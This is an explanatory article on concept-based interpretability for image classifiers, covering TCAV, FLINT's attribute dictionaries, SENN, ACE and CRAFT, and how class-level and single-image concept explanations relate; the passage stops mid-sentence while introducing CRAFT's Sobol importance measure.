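# Visual concepts shared across classes in image classifiers: how they are discovered and how class-level and single-image explanations are checked against each other

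## Concepts, classes and single images

Concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's decisions in terms of visual patterns a person could point to, such as stripes, wheels or long sleeves. It is usually applied to image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Many patterns appear in more than one class. For example, a network that separates cars from trucks may contain a single internal quantity that rises for wheels in both. Researchers search for such shared patterns, name them, and use the names to explain individual predictions. They usually choose a name after looking at only a handful of images, so they need to check whether it still fits new ones.

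### From pixels to a class score

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) contains 70,000 greyscale photographs of clothing and accessories from the online shop Zalando. Each is 28 by 28 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, including Pullover, Coat and Shirt. A classifier receives each photograph as 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its activations, from the output of the layer before. The layers between the pixels and the final scores are called hidden layers. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer slides small filters over the picture. A filter is a small grid of weights, such as 3 × 3. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights match a vertical edge gives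 high values wherever there is a vertical edge. The grid of values that one filter produces is called a channel. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) describe a network for handwritten digits in pictures of this size. It has 32 channels in the first convolutional layer, 64 in the second, then a layer of 100 numbers with no spatial arrangement, then ten outputs. A convolutional layer's activations form a block of width × height × channels, and most methods for finding concepts search a block like this.

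The ten outputs are the logits, one raw score per class, and they can take any value. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 4 for Pullover, 3 for Coat, 2 for Shirt and 0 for each of the other seven classes. The probabilities are about 61%, 23%, 8% and 1% each. Explanations of a prediction often use the logit, which is practical because the exponential in softmax stretches the gaps between scores. In an example in *Ensemble Kalman Inversion* (2018), a network classifies a handwritten 0 correctly but also gives a score to 6, which softmax reduces to almost zero.

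### What a heat map leaves out

The most common way to explain a single prediction is to lay a heat map over the image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the output. The general term for this is input attribution. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes and then criticises one method, which takes the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel. For the class Pullover, this measures how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter.

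If the map for a pullover highlights the left sleeve, the sleeve's length may have mattered, or its straight outer edge, the gap between arm and body, or the ribbing of the knit. The map can't distinguish these features because they all lie on roughly the same pixels. *CRAFT* (2022), which introduced one of the concept methods, describes this limitation as the difference between "where" the model looks and "what" it sees there.

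In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) computed a heat map for a photograph that a network had classified as a Northern Flicker. The map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape mattered. In their experiments, the maps highlighted the head or upper body for almost any bird. When they split the flicker prediction up by channel, the most relevant pattern was a dotted texture, mostly on the bird's torso.

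It can be hard to tell from a heat map even which part of a picture mattered to a network. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to determine whether it relied on the object or the caption. They then showed heat maps to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption had each been to the network. People correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The object and caption were in different parts of the picture, so location alone should have been enough to tell which mattered more. However, the study covered only two kinds of heat map and an artificial task.

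*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) categorizes the heat map as an implicit explanation, one that a viewer has to complete. The map highlights a region, and the viewer recognizes what it shows, such as a sleeve. Concept methods try to get both the region and what it shows from the network.

### Concepts, supplied and discovered

Definitions of "concept" vary. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) works with notions that natural language can describe, such as "ear" or "fluffy ear", and also quotes a stricter definition that requires a concept to be important for the model's decision. The stricter definition assumes this importance, which researchers ought to test. It is more useful to define a concept as a visual pattern that recurs across images and to which some quantity inside the classifier responds, and to test separately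 whether that quantity affects the output.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept mathematically. It splits the classifier into two parts, $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ turns an image $x$ into activations at some hidden layer and $g$ turns those activations into class scores. A concept is a function that gives each image a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). To find a concept inside the network, a method must compute it from the activations $h(x)$ alone. We can call whatever does this computation a detector. It may be a single channel, a weighted combination of channels, or a small extra network.

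TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues proposed as an alternative to heat maps, builds a detector for a concept the user chooses. The user collects one set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a second set of random images. TCAV runs both sets through the classifier, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to the dividing plane. For each zebra photograph, TCAV then computes a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activations move along that vector. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. Any two sets of images, even random ones, yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training many times, typically 500, and keep a concept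 only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. On two widely used networks, they found that stripes were relevant to zebras and red to fire engines. Some results were troubling, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron".

However, someone has to think of stripes first. Discovery methods instead search the activations for recurring structure without concept labels, and a person then names what they find. These methods include attribute functions, which a second network learns from the classifier's hidden layers, and sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

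Concepts need checking even when people supply them through labeled images. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) rates models that learn concepts without labels as low-trust by definition, because nobody controls what they learn. This seems too hasty, because even when a person collects images with a concept in mind, the resulting vector may respond to something else the images share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the example photographs were full of suits.

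### One sleeve, three classes

Discovery methods also differ in which images they search. As Kůr and colleagues describe the method ICE, the user feeds in images of one chosen class and gets back a small set of directions that together approximate the activations. Such a method might return one direction for long sleeves when run on pullovers and a different one when run on coats. The procedure does not connect the two directions, and each is a class-specific concept.

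A shared concept contributes to the prediction of more than one class. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) trained a single dictionary of 25 attribute functions for all ten FashionMNIST classes. Attribute 24 detects long sleeves and is relevant for Pullover, Coat and Shirt. Such a concept helps rule out trousers, sandals and bags, but it can do little to separate a coat from a pullover, which requires other information.

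A shared concept dictionary helps explain misclassifications. If a classifier labels a coat as a pullover, the reader can compare how each concept contributed to the two logits. If the sleeves raised both, the reader can look for other concepts that favored pullover. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) cite the analysis of misclassifications as one benefit of a shared set, and object that class-specific sets give only a limited view of how a model reuses its concepts.

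### The class and the photograph

A global explanation lists the concepts that matter for a class as a whole, which for Pullover might be long sleeves, a closed front and a ribbed hem. A local explanation lists the concepts that mattered for the prediction on one image. For the photograph with a Pullover logit of 4, long sleeves might have contributed 2.5, the closed front 1 and the hem 0.5.

Some published local explanations measure how much a concept contributed to a class score for a single image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built a classifier in which the concept contributions add up exactly to the logit, and reported that the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the School Bus score for one picture of a school bus. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which builds on TCAV, gives an example in which a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian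 logit.

Parekh and colleagues derive the global explanation from the local ones. They score each attribute on every image that the classifier assigns to a class, or on a random subset of those images, and average the scores. This average can hide exceptions. If the sleeves drive the prediction on 95 out of 100 pullovers but are folded behind the garment on the other five, "long sleeves matter for Pullover" is a fair statement about the class, even though it is false for those five images. A list of everything a network has learned to detect also does not show which items it used on a particular image, as Achtibat and colleagues point out.

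The two levels also share labels. Someone looked at a few images that strongly activated the detector for attribute 24, saw long sleeves in them and labeled the attribute "long sleeves". When the detector responds to a new photograph, the single-image explanation reuses that label without anyone inspecting the attribute again. The label is correct only if the detector is responding to the same thing as before.

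### Three things to check

A test of a concept may answer any of three questions:

1. Does the detector respond to the same pattern in different images?
2. Does it respond to the same pattern in different classes?
3. Does the classifier use it?

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the term concept consistency for whether a concept activates for similar patterns across images. This includes images from different classes, but consistency across classes is worth checking separately, because finding that a detector responds to sleeves in a hundred pullovers doesn't show what it responds to in coats. The result can also depend on what counts as the same pattern. On QuickDraw, a collection of simple sketches, Parekh and colleagues found an attribute that contributes to both Dog and Lion. It responds to very similar strokes in the two classes, but the strokes are the ears and mouth of the dogs and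 the mane of the lions. The attribute is therefore consistent across the two classes if it is named after its strokes, but not if it is named "ears".

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the classifier used to make its prediction. A strong response to a concept is weak evidence that the classifier used it. Achtibat and colleagues found that the images that activate a channel most are not always the ones on which the channel matters to the prediction. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee complete faithfulness in their own method, because its attribute functions take input from the classifier's hidden layers but the classifier and interpreter have separate final parts.

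A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. A clothing classifier contains two detectors, A and B, both labelled "long sleeves". Detector A responds to sleeves on every pullover, coat and shirt in the test set, but the later layers give it no weight, so setting its activation to zero on all images changes no logits. Detector B contributes strongly to the Pullover and Coat logits, and removing it turns many correct predictions into errors. It responds to sleeves on every pullover, but on coats it responds to the dark vertical line where the front opens, which looks much like the edge of a sleeve at 28 × 28 pixels. B would appear consistent if tested only on pullovers, and removing it would show that it is important, but the explanation "this is a coat because of its long sleeves" would still be false.

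## Learning attribute functions with the classifier

Attribute 24, the long-sleeve detector from FashionMNIST, comes from FLINT (Framework to Learn with INTerpretation), a method Parekh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2021. FLINT trains an ordinary image classifier, the predictor $f$, together with a second network, the interpreter $g$. The interpreter condenses the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers into a short list of attribute activations and predicts the class from that list alone. When both networks predict the same class, the user can read the list as an explanation of the prediction.

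Parekh and colleagues use two networks because they regard prediction and interpretation as related but separate tasks. A classifier needs accuracy, while an interpreter needs a few attributes that people can understand, and a single network built for both may do worse at one of them. Training minimises the sum of two losses, which are numbers that shrink as a network gets better at its task:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathcal{L}_{pred}(f) + \mathcal{L}_{int}(f, g)$$

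The first loss is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability. The second covers the requirements placed on the interpreter. Both losses adjust the classifier's weights, so its hidden layers also change to meet those requirements. FLINT therefore explains a slightly different classifier from the one that training on the same images without an interpreter would have produced.

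### From hidden layers to attributes

For an image $x$, the interpreter works in three steps:

1. The classifier processes the image as usual. FLINT takes the activations of one or two chosen hidden layers and joins them into one long vector, $f_{\mathcal{I}}(x)$.
2. A shallow network $\Psi$, with about three layers, turns this vector into $J$ non-negative numbers, $\phi_1(x)$ to $\phi_J(x)$. Each $\phi_j$ is an attribute function, and together they form the dictionary $\Phi$.
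3. A linear layer multiplies each activation by a weight $w_{j,c}$ for each class $c$ and adds up the products to get that class's logit, which then goes through softmax.

In symbols:

$$\Phi(x) = \Psi(f_{\mathcal{I}}(x)), \qquad g(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^\top \Phi(x))$$

With 25 attributes and ten classes, $W$ holds 250 weights. Every attribute has a weight for every class, so classes can share attributes. For example, a sleeve attribute can have large positive weights for Pullover, Coat and Shirt and a negative weight for Sandal. Its activation on a given photograph is the same number for every class, and only the weight differs.

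The last step is simple so that a person can follow it. Parekh and colleagues note that a decision tree could replace the linear layer, but they used the linear layer throughout. Most of the pattern recognition happens earlier, in the classifier's own layers and in $\Psi$, which are no easier to interpret than any other neural network.

The interpreter is small compared with the classifier. For MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST, the classifier was based on LeNet, an early convolutional network, and had about 800,000 trainable weights, while the interpreter had 70,000. For QuickDraw and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), the classifier was based on ResNet18, a deeper network, and had 11 million weights, while the interpreter had 530,000. The interpreter took its input from the last convolutional layer of the LeNet-based classifier.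 In the ResNet-based classifier, which has eight blocks of layers, it used the outputs of the sixth and seventh blocks and skipped the eighth for a reason related to sharing concepts across classes.

### What the losses reward

The interpreter's loss has three parts, and the weights $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set how much each one counts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{int} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{of} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{if} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{cd}$$

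The output-fidelity loss $\mathcal{L}_{of}$ pushes the interpreter to agree with the classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{of} = -\sum_{x} g(x)^\top \log f(x)$$

Suppose the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An interpreter that copied them exactly would have a loss of 0.80, while one that put all its probability on the first class would have a loss of 0.36. In this form, the term rewards confident agreement on the winning class more than matching the probabilities. This is a drawback when comparing the winning class with the runner-up, because the term does little to make the interpreter's score for the runner-up accurate.

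Agreement alone would not make the attributes correspond to anything visible. FLINT therefore adds a decoder $d$, a network that tries to redraw the image from the attribute activations, and penalises the squared difference between the result and the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{if} = \sum_{x} \lVert d(\Phi(x)) - x \rVert^2$$

On CIFAR-10, the decoder has to produce 3,072 pixel values from 36 activations. It can't do this well unless the activations record something about the picture's appearance beyond its class.

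The third part, $\mathcal{L}_{cd}$, is meant to make explanations short without leaving most of the dictionary unused. It relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. To compute the entropy of a list of activations $v$, FLINT first applies softmax to get proportions $p_i$:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}$$

The loss combines three terms:

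$$\mathcal{L}_{cd} = \sum_{x} \mathcal{E}(\Phi(x)) \;-\; \mathcal{E}(\bar{\Phi}) \;+\; \eta \sum_{x} \lVert \Phi(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $\bar{\Phi}$ is the average of the activations over a batch, the group of images the networks process before each weight update. The first term favours low entropy on each image, so that a few attributes dominate. The second favours high entropy for the batch average, so that different images use different attributes.

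Entropy can be low for each image and still be high for the batch average. For example, take a dictionary of three attributes and a batch of three images with activations (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). Each image has an entropy of about 0.18. The batch average is (1.33, 1.33, 1.33), which has an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three attributes.

The last term, the $\ell_1$ penalty, sums the activations and keeps them from growing too large. Minimizing entropy encourages them to grow. For example, changing (4, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 0) lowers the entropy from 0.18 to less than 0.01. Parekh and colleagues found that training often went badly without the $\ell_1$ penalty. Many other methods use an $\ell_1$ penalty alone to keep explanations short. On QuickDraw, adding the entropy terms reduced the number of important attributes per image by nearly one.

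### The order of training

Introducing all the losses at once often led to very poor results, so FLINT adds them in stages. For the first two epochs (passes through the training images), it uses only the classification and reconstruction losses. By then the classifier is reasonably accurate, and its output is a useful target for the interpreter. FLINT adds the output fidelity loss in the third epoch and the entropy and $\ell_1$ terms in the fourth.

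The exact timing of these losses matters little. On CIFAR-10, Parekh and colleagues trained for 25 epochs and tried introducing output fidelity at nine points, always adding the entropy and $\ell_1$ terms one epoch later. The classifier's accuracy stayed between 84.2% and 85.0%. Explanations got worse only when the losses were introduced very late. An image had 2.6 important attributes on average with a start in epoch 3, and 4.5 with a start in epoch 24, which left almost no time to train the interpreter for conciseness.

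The researchers raised the loss weight $\gamma$ until the reconstruction loss fell by at least half during training. This required a value of 0.8 on the greyscale datasets MNIST and FashionMNIST, 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on QuickDraw. They describe their choices of the loss weights $\delta$ and $\eta$ as mostly heuristic and report that small changes made little difference, although too strong an $\ell_1$ penalty reduced agreement with the classifier.

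### Explaining a classifier that already exists

FLINT can also explain an already trained classifier. This variant keeps the classifier's weights fixed, omits the classification loss, and trains only $\Psi$, the linear layer and the decoder. The attributes can therefore use only the information already in the hidden layers.

This variant is more useful for auditing a network already in use, because it explains that network rather than a separate one trained jointly with an interpreter. It also helps address the concern that attributes from joint training may exist partly because of the interpreter's losses. Parekh and colleagues applied the variant to classifiers trained only for accuracy, with the same settings except for a lower $\beta$ on CIFAR-10. They again obtained attributes that several classes used, and the interpreter still agreed with the classifier on roughly 90% of images or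 more.

Later work started from the fixed classifier. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) introduced VisCoIN, which keeps the shallow network on hidden layers and the linear layer on top. It replaces the entropy terms with an $\ell_1$ penalty and a second penalty that discourages attributes from duplicating one another. Its decoder is a pretrained image generator, which produces much more realistic pictures than a decoder trained only to match pixels.

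### An earlier design: the self-explaining network

FLINT was partly a response to the self-explaining neural network, or SENN. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, which is easy to interpret because each feature has a coefficient and the prediction is the sum of their products. They kept the sum but let neural networks compute both parts:

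$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the image, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its coefficient. For a classifier, each concept has one coefficient per class. As in FLINT, a decoder has to reconstruct the image from the concepts, and a sparsity penalty keeps most concepts inactive.

The coefficients in SENN depend on the image, whereas FLINT's weights are the same for every image. Without a further restriction, SENN could give a diagonal stroke a large positive coefficient on one handwritten 7 and a negative one on an almost identical 7. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a penalty:

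$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J^h_x \rVert$$

The first quantity is the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. The second is the rate expected from the coefficients and from how the concepts change with each pixel (the matrix $J^h_x$). When the two match, the network behaves like a linear model near $x$, and $\theta(x)$ can be read as its coefficients. However, the penalty covers only small changes to an image, so two coats that look quite different can still have different coefficients for the same concept.

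This makes SENN harder to use for explaining a whole class. Parekh and colleagues classify it as a method for local explanations only. A user could average each concept's contribution over all coat images, but a low average might mean that the concept was rarely present or that its coefficient varied from image to image. In FLINT, an attribute's weight for the Coat class is fixed, so only its activation varies.

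SENN has the clear advantage that its sum of concepts is the prediction, so there is no separate classifier that the explanation might misrepresent. But when Parekh and colleagues compared it with FLINT, using the published SENN code and the same number of concepts, SENN was slower to train and less accurate on some datasets. On FashionMNIST, SENN reached 84.2%, against 90.5% for FLINT's classifier. On CIFAR-10, SENN reached 77.8% and FLINT's classifier 84.5%, though part of that gap may come from differences in the design of the underlying networks. Their accuracy was almost equal on QuickDraw. SENN took about four and a half times as long to train on MNIST and almost nine times as long on QuickDraw, mainly because its penalty requires derivatives with respect to every pixel.

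### Scale and accuracy

The main experiments used four datasets with ten classes each. For QuickDraw, Parekh and colleagues selected 10,000 sketches from each of ten classes, including Ant, Banana, Dog and Lion, and kept 2,000 per class for testing. On a single graphics processor, FLINT took about nine minutes to train on MNIST and 26 minutes on CIFAR-10. Training the interpreter with the classifier on CIFAR-10 took only around 10% longer than training the classifier alone.

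Parekh and colleagues also used CIFAR-100 and CUB-200 to test whether the approach works with more classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small colour photographs, with 500 training images per class. CUB-200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, which they scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. They enlarged the dictionary and gave the decoder more layers. For CUB-200, they started with a classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs.

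The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first four rows are averages over four training runs, and the last two come from single runs.

| Images | Classes | Attributes | Classifier trained alone | Classifier trained with interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 25 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 25 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 36 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
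| QuickDraw | 10 | 24 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 72 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 69.9 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 180 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |

Adding an interpreter barely changes the classifier's accuracy. The drop from 84.7% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 is no larger than the variation between runs. The interpreter itself is less accurate on most of the datasets, by 3.6 points on FashionMNIST and 2.6 on CUB-200. Parekh and colleagues suggest removing doubts about faithfulness by discarding the classifier's final layers and letting the interpreter make the decisions. A user who did this would get the accuracy in the last column.

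The gap can be wider on harder tasks. In the 2024 paper, Parekh and colleagues retested FLINT on images of 256 by 256 pixels with a larger network, ResNet50. FLINT's interpreter reached 77.2% on CUB-200, compared with 80.56% for the plain classifier. On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, it reached 75.95%, compared with 82.28%. Their newer method, VisCoIN, also uses a concept dictionary and narrowed the gaps to 1.1 and 2.4 points.

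### One coat and the class of coats

FLINT calculates how much an attribute mattered from its activation and its weight. If both networks assign image $x$ to class $\hat{y}$, attribute $j$ contributes its activation times its weight, $\phi_j(x)\, w_{j,\hat{y}}$, to the interpreter's logit for that class. The relevance score divides this by the largest absolute contribution on the same image:

$$r_j(x) = \frac{\phi_j(x)\, w_{j,\hat{y}}}{\max_i |\phi_i(x)\, w_{i,\hat{y}}|}$$

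The score lies between −1 and 1. An attribute scores zero if it is inactive or if its weight for the class is zero. The relevance of an attribute to a whole class $c$ is the average of these scores over the $n_c$ training images that the classifier assigns to it:

$$R_j(c) = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{x\,:\,\hat{y}(x)=c} r_j(x)$$

The average for each class covers the images that the classifier assigns to it, whatever their true labels, so a shirt classified as a coat counts towards Coat. This is sensible because the aim is to describe what the network classifies as a coat. The local explanation of an image lists the attributes whose relevance exceeds a chosen threshold, and the global explanation lists the class-attribute pairs whose average relevance exceeds the same threshold.

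A made-up interpreter has two attributes, sleeve and collar, with weights of 1.5 and 1.0 for the class Coat. Both networks classify two photographs as Coat.

| | Sleeve activation | Collar activation | Sleeve contribution | Collar contribution | Sleeve relevance | Collar relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coat | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Second coat | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1 |
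| Average | | | | | 0.575 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the global explanation of Coat includes the sleeve, because its average relevance is 0.575. The local explanation of the second coat excludes it, because its relevance there is 0.15, and the class average doesn't show this exception.

An attribute's relevance also depends on how much the other attributes contribute. Suppose a third coat has a sleeve activation of 0.2, as low as on the second, and a collar activation of only 0.1. The contributions are 0.3 and 0.1. The sleeve now has a relevance of 1 because no other attribute contributes more. The contributions should therefore appear beside the relevance scores, at least when an explanation needs to show how strong the evidence was and not just how the attributes ranked.

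The global score is defined as an average of local scores, so the two levels can't contradict each other once we know the individual values. This guarantees only that the numbers agree, because activations and weights don't record which pixels caused the response. Every entry in the table would be the same if the sleeve attribute had responded to a row of buttons on the second coat.

### What makes classes share an attribute

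An interpreter could match the classifier's predictions perfectly without explaining anything if it had one attribute per class, each a copy of that class's logit. The explanation for every coat would then be that the coat attribute was active. Parekh and colleagues knew about this problem and encountered it in practice.

When the interpreter read the last block of the ResNet, only one attribute was active on any image, and each attribute belonged to only one class. The likely reason is that activations so close to the output are already sorted by class, so copying the classes is the easiest way to satisfy the losses. Adjusting the weights of the losses could in principle have corrected this, but it proved much harder than having the interpreter read earlier layers.

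Raising $\beta$, the weight on output fidelity, also made the attributes exclusive to single classes and increased the reconstruction loss. The researchers had to lower $\beta$ from 0.5 on MNIST to 0.1 on QuickDraw, and from 0.6 to 0.3 for the already trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

Reconstruction has the opposite effect. If the only active attribute for a photograph represents "coat", the decoder has just one number from which to reconstruct that particular coat, and it can produce little better than a typical one. It does better if separate attributes represent the sleeves, the collar and the outline. Since pullovers also have sleeves, using the same sleeve attribute for both classes saves space in a dictionary of limited size.

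Class-exclusive attributes can satisfy both entropy terms, even though Parekh and colleagues included high entropy for the batch average partly to prevent them. In the earlier example with three images, the sneaker, the coat and the bag could each have activated an attribute exclusive to its class and still satisfied both terms. With 25 attributes and ten classes, two or three exclusive attributes per class would spread the activations widely enough. Low entropy per image can even encourage exclusive attributes, since it favours a single dominant attribute. Parekh and colleagues kept the influence of entropy low for the ResNet because a network of that depth could easily end up with class-exclusive attributes.

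The choice of layer therefore involves a compromise, because an interpreter that reads a layer closer to the output agrees with the classifier more often, but its attributes retain less information about the image. On QuickDraw, interpreters that read only the 9th, 13th or 16th convolutional layer of the ResNet agreed with the classifier 78.0%, 85.6% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. The average number of attributes per image with a relevance above 0.2 was about 1.9 for the first two layers and 1.6 for the 16th, which also gave the worst reconstruction.

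Parekh and colleagues looked for a value of $\beta$ that gave high agreement, for example at least 90%, while avoiding exclusive attributes. Sharing was therefore one of the conditions for accepting a setting. The shared attributes FLINT finds show that a classifier's hidden layers can support them, but not that its final layers combine patterns in the same way, since other settings on the same network can produce a dictionary with no sharing.

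### How much sharing appeared

For each of the four smaller collections, Parekh and colleagues counted the class-attribute pairs with an average relevance above 0.2. The last column gives the counts for classifiers they had trained beforehand without an interpreter.

| Images | Attributes | Possible pairs | Pairs above 0.2, joint training | Pairs above 0.2, existing classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
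| MNIST | 25 | 250 | 14 | 15 |
| FashionMNIST | 25 | 250 | 26 | 28 |
| QuickDraw | 24 | 240 | 24 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 360 | 32 | 26 |

The global explanations are short. Out of hundreds of possible pairs, at most about a tenth pass the threshold, which leaves an average of between 1.4 and 3.2 attributes per class. A person could review all of them in an afternoon. The counts for existing classifiers are similar, so joint training is not the reason the explanations are short.

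The totals from joint training are much weaker evidence of sharing. On FashionMNIST, 26 pairs among 25 attributes mean that at least one attribute is paired with two or more classes. The other totals don't prove that any attribute is shared. The 24 pairs on QuickDraw could come from 24 attributes with one class each, or from eight attributes with three classes each and 16 that never pass the threshold. On MNIST, at least 11 of the 25 attributes fall below the threshold for every class. To measure sharing, we would need the number of classes paired with each attribute.

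Individual examples fill part of this gap. The sleeve attribute in FashionMNIST is relevant to three classes, and a wheel attribute in CIFAR-10 is relevant to both cars and trucks. For a survey on QuickDraw, Parekh and colleagues picked ten attributes that formed 17 relevant attribute-class pairs. If those 17 pairs are among the 24 in the table, the remaining 14 attributes have at most seven pairs, so at least seven of them have none. In that case, QuickDraw's dictionary contains a core of attributes with several classes each and many that hardly matter.

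In the larger datasets, classes almost have to share attributes because there are fewer attributes than classes. The dictionary has 180 attributes for the 200 classes in CUB-200, and 72 for the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Parekh and colleagues show CUB-200 attributes for yellow heads, red heads, blue faces and long orange or red legs, each with an average relevance above 0.5 for several kinds of bird. These look like features a birdwatcher might use. But a shortage of attributes can also force unrelated patterns into a single attribute, as became obvious when the researchers tried very small dictionaries.

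The threshold also affects the totals. A threshold of 0.2 includes an attribute that makes a fifth of the strongest contribution on every image, as well as one that makes the strongest contribution on a fifth of the images and none on the rest. It excludes attributes that count strongly against a class, such as a sleeve that lowers the score for Sandal, because their relevance is negative.

Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT without the reconstruction loss. They report that the attributes still overlapped heavily, presumably between classes, and that explanations were still short. But for most attributes, they could no longer find a consistent pattern in the images that activated them most. With the reconstruction loss, very few attributes had this problem. They judged this by looking at the images, and they acknowledge that the benefit of the reconstruction loss can only be judged subjectively.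 Still, the result means that a dictionary can have many relevant pairs even when most of its attributes have no identifiable meaning.

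## Dictionaries of concepts shared by all classes

FLINT trains its dictionary partly to reproduce the classifier's predictions, so how much the classes share concepts depends on how heavily the loss weights those predictions. Other methods search for concepts in the activations of a trained classifier. Early ones searched each class separately, while later ones use sparse autoencoders to search all classes at once.

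### One class at a time

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds the concepts of one class by cutting up its photographs. They tried it on 100 of the 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet, with 50 training images per class and a convolutional network called Inception-V3. ACE has four steps:

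1. It divides each image into 15 regions, then into 50 and into 80, so that the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture.
2. It resizes every piece to the classifier's input size, runs it through the classifier and records the activations at a late layer.
3. It sorts the pieces into 25 clusters with similar activations, keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each cluster, and discards clusters whose pieces come from only a few images.
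4. It computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using the pieces as the example images.

The clusters can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test. For the class Basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

ACE assumes that image pieces with similar activations look alike to a person. This assumption failed when Parekh and colleagues ran ACE on their own CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw classifiers. After trying various settings, they used 100 images per class, five pieces per image and 12 clusters. On CIFAR-10, the clusters mixed bits of background with unrelated parts of objects. On QuickDraw, most pieces were useless even before clustering, because they showed blank paper or a large chunk of the drawing. The only partial success was a cluster for the Ant class,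 in which two pieces showed a blob with small feelers.

The researchers attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the classifiers, since earlier work had shown that activations track human judgements of similarity only for certain networks trained on ImageNet. Image size may also have mattered, as a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image contains only about 200 pixels. Either way, ACE needs a classifier whose activations already group images as people would, and whether they do is part of what the user wants to find out.

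*CRAFT* criticises ACE for putting each piece in a single cluster, even if the piece shows several things. CRAFT instead takes rectangular crops from the images that the classifier assigns to a class and records their activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop and one column per channel. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates $A$ as the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

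$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose a layer has three channels and CRAFT finds the directions (2, 1, 0) for "saw blade" and (0, 1, 3) for "vegetation". A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) then contains two units of saw blade and one of vegetation. For a new photograph, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the amount of each concept. The concepts it found for the class Chain Saw appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

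If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. This often splits the mixture into parts that are easier to recognise.

To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts of all concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and passes the altered activations through the rest of the network. The total Sobol index is the share of the resulting variation in the class score $Y$ that involves concept $i$:

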